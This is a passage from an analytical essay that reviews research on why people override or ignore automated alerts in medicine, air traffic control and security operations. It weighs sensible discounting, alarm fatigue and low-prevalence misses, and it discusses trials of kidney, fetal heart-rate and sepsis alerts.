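The share of overrides that are appropriate can vary widely between types of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014) covered 157,483 alerts. Reviewers considered 53% of overrides appropriate overall, but 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for kidney alerts. Discounting all alerts equally would have been reasonable for allergy alerts but a poor policy for kidney alerts.

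The same kind of alert can also deserve different treatment in different places. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that prescribers in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Allergy alerts were among those that reviewers most often thought prescribers had been wrong to override, which is the opposite of the usual American result.

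*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined drug interaction alerts in American primary care, where the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who were the most likely to be overriding too much, and considered 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The rest included drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system. Even these clinicians were usually right, but an error rate of nearly a third is hard to describe as careful discounting when the errors carry such risks.

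Doctors who are choosing between alerts, rather than dismissing nearly all of them, should heed relevant alerts more often than irrelevant ones. In the figures that Park and colleagues report for the Seoul emergency department, doctors heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%) and 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones (4%), so they were clearly telling the two apart to some extent. A count of appropriate overrides can't show this, because if 93% of alerts are irrelevant, someone who overrides everything without reading will be right 93% of the time.

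Ray and colleagues suggest a similar test. If prescribers were simply worn out, they would override every kind of alert at much the same rate. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, override rates varied a lot between kinds of alert, but inappropriate overrides were most common for drug interactions. Ray and colleagues think these prescribers may have judged the relevance of each kind of alert and underestimated it for drug interactions, perhaps because of how the software presented them.

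Override rates can also overstate how often people ignore flags. A doctor may override a drug interaction alert to finish the prescription, then later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives this as one reason why 88.4% of the prescribers in its survey rated the system at least moderately useful, even though its alerts were frequently overridden.

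### Harm after overridden alerts

The most obvious objection is that some of these overrides preceded injuries to patients. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for such harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. One intensive care study found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. In a study of dose alerts, the figures were 5.0 and 1.3.

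A defender of the doctors can reply that anyone who doesn't act on every alert will sometimes miss a true one. An injury after an override therefore doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable, especially when most alerts are false. The studies also found associations, which may reflect other differences between the patients whose alerts doctors wrongly overrode and the rest.

The reply works for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it works less well here. The reviewers judged the overrides by criteria based on guidelines and patients' records, and injury followed the overrides they considered wrong several times as often as the others. Information that separated the more dangerous cases from the safer ones was therefore often available. A doctor who knew it should have used it to estimate p, instead of relying on the average for all alerts. Even if it is sensible to discount a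 whole category of alerts, doctors should not overlook relevant information in a particular patient's record.

### When the stakes are high

A second objection is that "most of these flags are false" is never a sufficient reason to ignore them. Whether to act also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless response, a person should act on a flag that has only a 0.1% chance of being true. Designers often set alarms to go off easily for this reason. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested a system set to produce four false alarms for every miss. The system improved both the accuracy of people's responses and their performance on another task, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that systems prone to misses appear to do more harm than those prone to false alarms.

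This argument is correct that a low positive predictive value alone does not justify overriding a flag. But it is incomplete, because high stakes can also make a needless response more harmful. Withholding a drug because of a false allergy alert, for example, may leave a sick patient with a worse treatment.

People can also do something between acting fully and ignoring the flag, which is to check it. If checking costs C_check and reliably gives the right answer, it is better than ignoring the flag whenever

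p > C_check / C_miss

A check usually takes much less time and effort than a full response, so this threshold can be very low. A dispatcher might reasonably refuse to send a doctor on a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest and still have good reason to ask the caller one more question. When the students in the simulated plant could check alarms, they checked ones they would otherwise have ignored. Discounting flags is therefore easier to defend when checking is slow or unreliable than when a few seconds would show whether the flag is right.

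The rule's result also depends on whose interests are counted. The person who receives a flag bears the interruption and extra work, while the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else. Manzey and colleagues remark that ignoring alarms can be rational for the operator without being right for safety. A doctor who gives too much weight to their own time can follow the rule perfectly and still override alerts that the patient would want them to heed.

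### False alerts in air traffic control

If false alarms teach people to discount true ones, the effect should appear in jobs where false alarms are common. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts to test whether controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected true ones.

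They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on an almost identical sample, also found no link between the rate of false alerts and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

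The cost rule predicts much the same behaviour as this study found, so the study is not a counterexample to it. More than half of the alerts were true, and missing a real conflict is far worse than turning an aircraft needlessly, so controllers had good reason to keep responding. They could also check the radar, which let them leave false alerts unanswered without neglecting true ones. The study is evidence against the simpler idea that any large number of false alarms will make people stop responding.

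One of its results does resemble harmful discounting, because controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise. These may be the conflicts where an alert is most useful and where controllers are least likely to confirm it by looking for themselves.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier American government report, compared alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. The aviation authority had requested the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers at the centres that handle aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts. Many of these alerts involved military or training flights that had arranged their movements in advance, and 31% of all conflict alerts at the centres lasted 12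 seconds or less, too short for any response to have taken effect.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the full sample led to an official operational error. That is reassuring about the typical unanswered alert, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 500. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance. Their estimate is far higher than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false because it includes alerts that were technically valid but gave the controller no useful information. Allendoerfer and colleagues worried that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers, but their data did not test this.

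Neither study covers a system whose alerts are nearly all false, which is where discounting should be strongest. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes such a system. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace over 11 months and classified 313 as false. At that ratio, a controller with only the alert to go on should change an aircraft's course if missing a true conflict is worse than making about 157 needless changes. Checking the radar first takes a few seconds, so it could be worthwhile for all 315 alerts.

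## The view that volume and repetition wear attention down

A controller who checked all 315 of those alerts on the radar would be acting sensibly, but after a hundred false ones might start glancing at the screen without really looking. Alarm fatigue occurs when exposure to many alerts makes people respond less well to them, including to a true flag they would have handled better on its own.

Alarm fatigue and sensible discounting both lead people to ignore alerts, but they differ in whether the person would stand by the decision. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug safely before would override it again when rested. A doctor with alarm fatigue overrides an alert that they would have acted on when fresh. PSNet accepts that clinicians should ignore most alerts, but warns that they ignore critical ones along with the rest.

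The number of alerts makes it plausible that volume and repetition wear attention down. PSNet cites a study of adult intensive care in which monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day, or about one every eight minutes. There is also some evidence about alerts that deserved a response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which experts looked for wrongly overridden alerts about drugs that interact with warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of unimportant alerts that had appeared at the same time.

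People use "alarm fatigue" for at least three mechanisms. One is overload, where people have too much to read in the time available and skim an important flag along with the others. Another is learned neglect, or desensitisation, where people have dismissed an alert so often that they do it out of habit, even when they aren't busy. A third is rarity, where people searching for something that hardly ever appears tend to miss it when it does, even if they can take as long as they like.

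Overload should ease as soon as fewer alerts arrive at once, whereas learned neglect should build up over weeks and affect familiar alerts. Rarity depends on the share of flags that are true, so halving the number of flags would not help if that share stayed the same.

### Reminders in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from learned neglect. They studied the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software had issued 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested orders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug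 alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

The researchers then compared clinicians with one another. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

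The 30% fall could reflect overload, but it could also arise without any loss of attention. Suppose a doctor reads every reminder carefully but has time to act on only one per visit. If the number of reminders per visit rises from three to four, the acceptance rate drops from 33% to 25%, a relative fall of a quarter. This doctor is short of time, so being more alert would not raise the rate. The number of visits per year is also a poor measure of time pressure, since a part-time doctor can be just as rushed on the days they work.

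However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Their acceptance rate was 91% higher for each additional drug alert. If the total amount to read were wearing clinicians down, drug alerts should have lowered acceptance too. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this result, such as some patients taking many drugs, but such differences could also explain the 30% fall.

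Repeated reminders are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This might be habit, or a patient who refused a flu vaccine in October might have refused it again in November. Ancker and colleagues could not check by hand which of the more than one million alerts deserved acceptance, so they measured how often clinicians accepted alerts rather than how often they responded correctly.

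To look for learned neglect, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders month by month. If clinicians were learning to ignore them, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The result is only weak evidence against learned neglect, because six reminders is a small sample and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

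Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite have conflicting results. In a randomised study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, recipients' odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. Yet an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The Swedish dispatchers' compliance also showed no clear decline over nearly four years.

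### Nurses and hospital monitors

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, oxygen level or blood pressure leaves a set range. Most of these alarms need no action. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share needing attention or treatment ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. It was 3% to 13% in children's intensive care and 1% in the one study of a children's ward.

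Of the 24 observational studies in the review, only two examined whether nurses responded more slowly to patients with more alarms. In one, on an adult ward, nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. The researchers found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms. That fits fatigue better than discounting, because nurses who were discounting alarms should slow down as false alarms increase, not just as the total increases. But the difference was only 12 seconds, and nurses responded fastest to patients with a moderate number of alarms.

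In the other study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues placed up to six video cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By this standard, 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the general ward were actionable.

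The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm sounded with no clinician present. They included only alarm types that could signal a threat to life, and grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Time by which nurses had answered half | Time by which they had answered three-quarters |
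|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses typically took ten times as long to respond after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but nurses left some alarms for close to an hour. Only 58 ward alarms came after 80 or more non-actionable ones, so one long absence could account for many of the slow responses. If a monitor sounds 15 times while the nurse is busy elsewhere, those count as 15 slow responses.

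This is probably the best-known evidence for alarm fatigue on hospital wards, but it has a serious gap. Alarms counted as "potentially critical" because of their type, whether or not anything was wrong with the child. Overall, 1% of the ward's alarms were actionable, and at that rate only about four of the 428 alarms timed there would have been. The study therefore mostly shows how quickly nurses responded to alarms that required no action.

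The same pattern would appear if nurses were sensibly giving less weight to alarms that were likely to be needless. If a child's monitor has given 80 needless alarms in two hours, perhaps because the child keeps moving, the next one is probably needless too. Nurses could not easily tell when an alarm did need a response, because the message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

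Workload is another possible explanation, and Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for it. A later video study from the same hospital suggests that workload matters. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that the study found an average response time of over ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), factors affecting responses included the severity of the child's condition, the number of patients per nurse, how long the nurse had been working, and physical and mental fatigue. Some of these factors reflect ordinary fatigue, which a long shift can cause even without alarms.

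### Missing what rarely appears

The evidence on rarity is better because researchers know which cases contain a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that this "prevalence effect" occurs because, after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers, people give up each search sooner, often before they would have found the target.

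Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next image.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
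|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets before making corrections. Most of those misses were therefore slips that people noticed within moments. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would carry over to radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, whereas their own participants took less than three seconds per image. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately professionals read images.

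For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the regular workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the 14 radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

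Evans and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this with the 2003 study by Gur and colleagues. That study measured how well readers could tell diseased images from healthy ones, regardless of their threshold for reporting a problem. This ability can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report doubtful findings. A later reanalysis of the 2003 data found changes in readers' confidence that would fit that greater reluctance.

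A higher threshold for rare problems is a form of discounting, and Evans and colleagues think it is usually wise, because a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms, but these fell only from 27% to 20%, which could easily be chance. Under the standard statistical model of detection, a shift just large enough to explain that fall would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. Misses actually rose to 30%, which suggests that the radiologists also became worse at seeing the cancers. This is uncertain because the study included only 50 cancers and the clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways. In the laboratory, for example, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no real patient depended on their answers.

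More recent work has found the effect in other groups and tasks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners, and in drivers, who overlooked road hazards once these became rare. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). The rarest items may also have been less familiar to players, or harder to see. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for rare and common targets, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

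Most of these people were searching without a machine's flags. For someone who reviews only flagged cases, the prevalence of real problems equals the flags' positive predictive value, which was 15.4% in the invented example, compared with a base rate of 1%. Flags can therefore make a rare problem common enough among the reviewed cases for people to look for it properly, unless nearly all the flags are false.

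### Alert overload in security operations centres

In computer security, nearly all alerts can be unrelated to real attacks. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts from its detection software. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Yang and colleagues from one large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, if checking an alert took one minute, analysts would spend about 167 hours for each one linked to a true attack.

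Analysts can't read every alert at that ratio, so some alerts go unread. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity or rely too heavily on the software's severity scores. An attack scored as minor could then be missed even if every analyst is attentive. The problem in that case is a shortage of time, which needs a different remedy from worn-out attention.

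Evidence that analysts' judgement itself deteriorates is thin. Ndichu and colleagues rely on a 2022 interview study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in which analysts said they felt their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms. These impressions are useful, but they don't show how many true attacks the analysts missed or whether they would have caught them earlier in the shift. Only nine of the 87 main studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey used evidence from working security centres. The others used public test data, simulations or more limited evidence.

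The survey's definition of alert fatigue adds to the difficulty. A centre meets it if too many alerts go uninvestigated, if analysts mistake too many harmless alerts for attacks, or if their accuracy falls too far during a shift. Only the last of these describes analysts getting worse, so an understaffed centre that left too many alerts unopened would count as fatigued even if its analysts judged the rest correctly.

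### How to test for alarm fatigue

Medical research has the same problem with definitions. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one stated how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. If fatigue is defined as receiving many alerts, researchers can't test whether many alerts cause it.

A high override rate is no better as a measure, because people who sensibly discount alerts would also override most of them. Yet PSNet cites the fact that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings as evidence that alert fatigue is common. People can also ignore alerts completely without feeling worn down by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts, and one explained that this was because they did not rely on those alerts.

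Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is a large improvement because researchers must establish which alerts deserved a response, and a doctor who had always overridden 90% of alerts for good reasons would not count as fatigued. Ray and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

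Even this measure would not fully separate fatigue from discounting. Someone who gradually learns that most alerts are false will also respond less often, and so will miss more true ones. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts while keeping the share that are true the same. They could randomly assign people to a busy or a quiet stream, place known true alerts in both, and measure responses at the start and again after several weeks. If responses to the true alerts fell further in the busy stream, a difference in the share of true alerts could not explain it.

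Researchers would need to check that people in the busy stream had enough time to respond, since otherwise they would be measuring the effect of too few staff. To see what wears attention down, they could also vary how many alerts arrive at once, how often the same alert repeats and what share are true.

Evans and colleagues showed that researchers can place known cases in a real workflow, although adding 100 took them nine months. A test of alarm fatigue would need about 200 true alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct responses from 90% to 80%. On a children's ward where 1% of alarms are actionable, researchers would have to record about 20,000 alarms per group to get that many true alerts naturally, roughly 14 times as many as Bonafide and colleagues classified on the ward they studied.

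## The view that many correct flags give people nothing they can use

An experiment like that would show whether frequent alerts make people miss more true ones, but not whether the missed alerts would have helped anyone. A person can notice a true flag, believe it and still do nothing different. They may already know about the problem, the flag may come too late, or there may be no action that helps.

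On this view, people often ignore correct flags because the flags give them nothing they can use. A flag about a severe infection is no use to a doctor who is already treating it, and dismissing the flag does the patient no harm. After enough flags like this, the doctor may stop reading them, even if every one was correct.

The earlier formula for extra correct decisions can be extended to include the results of those decisions:

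benefit = correctable misses × compliance on those cases × benefit of each correct action

Persuading people to trust flags can increase only their compliance. If there are hardly any correctable misses, as in Copenhagen, or the right action achieves little, even full compliance will bring little benefit.

### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has no symptoms of its own, and doctors often miss it. A blood test can reveal it by showing a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an automatic alert for the condition on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals.

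The software applied a standard definition of the condition to each patient's creatinine results, so its alerts were almost never wrong. Laboratory errors caused false alerts for only 11 of the 6,030 patients. Doctors therefore had no good reason to dismiss the alerts as false.

The software randomly assigned each patient to have alerts shown or hidden. If alerts were shown, a message popped up when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. The message had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of low-risk tests, but it did not recommend a treatment for that patient.

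| | Alert hidden (2,971 patients) | Alert shown (3,059 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the problem list | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Injury worsened, or patient had dialysis or died, within 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% |

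Clinicians changed their care slightly, so they must have noticed some of the alerts, but patients did no better (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). One explanation is that doctors had no effective action to take. Wilson and colleagues describe kidney injury as a varied condition with no proven way to limit it.

However, the trial could not have shown this by itself, because the alerts changed so few decisions. About 21% of patients had one of the outcomes in the last row. If the alerts had led doctors to recognise the injury in an extra 7% of patients, and treatment had then prevented these outcomes in all of them, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points (7% × 21%). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 4.9 points. The alerts might also have improved care for patients whose injury doctors had already recognised, but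 the small changes in the table suggest they did not do so often.

Repeated alerts may also have weakened the response. The software generated about 38 alerts per patient, including the hidden ones, and they typically went to seven different clinicians.

A later trial in Nanjing is better evidence that the available actions do little. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert for a kidney condition, combined with recommended steps, on 2,208 adults. Doctors diagnosed the condition and intervened more often, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

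The wider evidence is a little more favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths where hospitals used alerts, but kidney injuries worsened in fewer patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes an earlier trial in Pennsylvania that found no overall benefit. A later analysis of the trial's data suggested that alerts might help most when the injury develops slowly. Doctors may be more likely to miss these injuries without an alert.

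### Higher death rates in two hospitals

The most worrying result in the trial by Wilson and colleagues came from the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days (59 of 379), compared with 8.6% of the other patients (33 of 386). In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but that difference could easily be chance.

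Before switching on the alerts at these two hospitals, the researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Extra fluids, harmful drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important care or led them to give unnecessary treatment.

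They consider chance an unlikely explanation because it would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. But that figure does not account for their having chosen the grouping afterwards. It is also hard to see how alerts that changed care so little overall could have caused seven extra deaths per 100 patients. The result is a reason to test such alerts for harm before installing them, but it is weak evidence that these alerts caused any deaths.

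### Monitoring babies' heart rates during labour

In the INFANT trial, staff received alerts and decided for themselves how to respond. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports that the trial recruited 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. All the women had continuous monitoring, which records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. For a random half, software also interpreted the recording and showed blue, yellow or red alerts, with red the most serious. The researchers expected this to help because they thought much poor care resulted from staff failing to recognise abnormal heart rates.

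The analysis covered 46,042 of the women. A poor outcome, meaning death, brain injury or certain other complications at birth, occurred in 172 babies with the software and 171 without, or 0.7% of each group. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.82 to 1.25, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. A sample of the children showed no difference in development between the groups at age two.

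Staff with the software took blood samples from the baby slightly more often than staff without it (10.3% of labours compared with 9.5%), but they did not deliver babies sooner after a red alert. The typical time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups. The researchers could measure this for staff who had not seen the alerts because they ran the software on all the recordings afterwards.

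A red alert did not make the right response obvious. Staff could wait, test the baby's blood, reduce a drug that was strengthening the contractions, or deliver the baby at once, perhaps by emergency surgery. The software did not recommend any of these or take account of how the labour was progressing. An expert who checked 473 recordings judged that only 58% of the last red alerts reflected a valid concern about the baby. In 27% of cases, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead.

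Even among valid alerts, most probably preceded a healthy birth. In the group with the software, 2,335 women had at least one red alert and 172 babies had a poor outcome. Even if all 172 births had involved a red alert, they would make up only about one in 14 of the births with one. Delivering at once after every red alert would therefore have meant many needless operations.

As part of the trial, specialists also reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood. They judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome for 14 of the 35 babies monitored with the software and 13 of the 36 monitored without it. Most of the preventable harm seemed to come from bad decisions staff made after they had recognised the abnormal heart rate, and an alert about the heart rate could not fix those decisions.

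*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review of this technology, objects that the same staff treated both groups, so the alerts might have improved care in both, as may have happened in Copenhagen. This could have hidden a benefit of the software, but it does not explain the bad decisions staff made after recognising a problem.

Reading these recordings better may also bring little benefit. In a commentary on the trial, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) note that continuous monitoring reduces seizures in newborns compared with listening to the heart at intervals, but has no clear effect on other harms to babies and leads to more operative deliveries. The software also looked for much the same features as the staff. According to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, one earlier review compared such software to a "second evaluator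 with similar instructions".

### Sepsis alerts that repeat what doctors know

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but an alert is useful only if it arrives before doctors have started them. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's score crossed the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, and 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. In 660 of the 843, the patient had received antibiotics promptly anyway. In the other 183, doctors had not treated the patient promptly. Those 183 were 7% of all the sepsis cases and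 one in every 38 flagged stays.

Alerts did not prompt the antibiotics those 660 patients received. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the earlier study left out stays in which the system could have issued a live alert. The figure of 183 only approximates the number of correctable misses. Some of those 183 patients' doctors may have suspected sepsis and still given antibiotics late, and an alert might have brought forward some of the treatment that counted as timely.

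Kamran and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They looked for the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then recalculated the model's accuracy using only scores from before particular moments. They measured accuracy mainly by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

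| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so a flag with a positive predictive value of 5% gave doctors almost no new information. Patients the model flagged before doctors suspected sepsis were no more likely to develop it than other patients.

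This test may somewhat understate the model's performance. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons, so an order does not prove that they suspected sepsis. Patients who never had such an order had their whole stay to reach a high score, which could also make the model look worse. Less information is available early in a stay, too. A simpler model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's.

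The larger fall fits the researchers' suspicion that Epic's model relied partly on doctors' own judgement. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had begun treatment. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including charges for care that clinicians ordered on the first day. These models predicted deaths in hospital almost as well as published models that used full medical records. A model can therefore score well in tests by detecting that doctors are worried, which the doctors already know.

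Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors' first relevant order. Its correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The second version performed much better than the first, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

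The head start may be smaller than it looks. Doctors could see the new model's alerts, so they may have placed some orders in response to them rather than because they suspected sepsis on their own. In the Oregon health system, about a quarter of correct flags gave no head start. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flags were still false. The study did not test whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

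### How to tell useless flags from ignored ones

The most direct test is to hide the flags, as the Copenhagen trial did for half its alerts, and record when people recognise each problem on their own. If they recognise most of the problems about as early as the system flags them, the flags are largely redundant. Otherwise, low compliance with visible flags needs another explanation, such as distrust or fatigue.

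A head start also has to be long enough to use. Two hours may be plenty of time to give antibiotics, but the 20 seconds that dispatchers typically had in Copenhagen may be too little.

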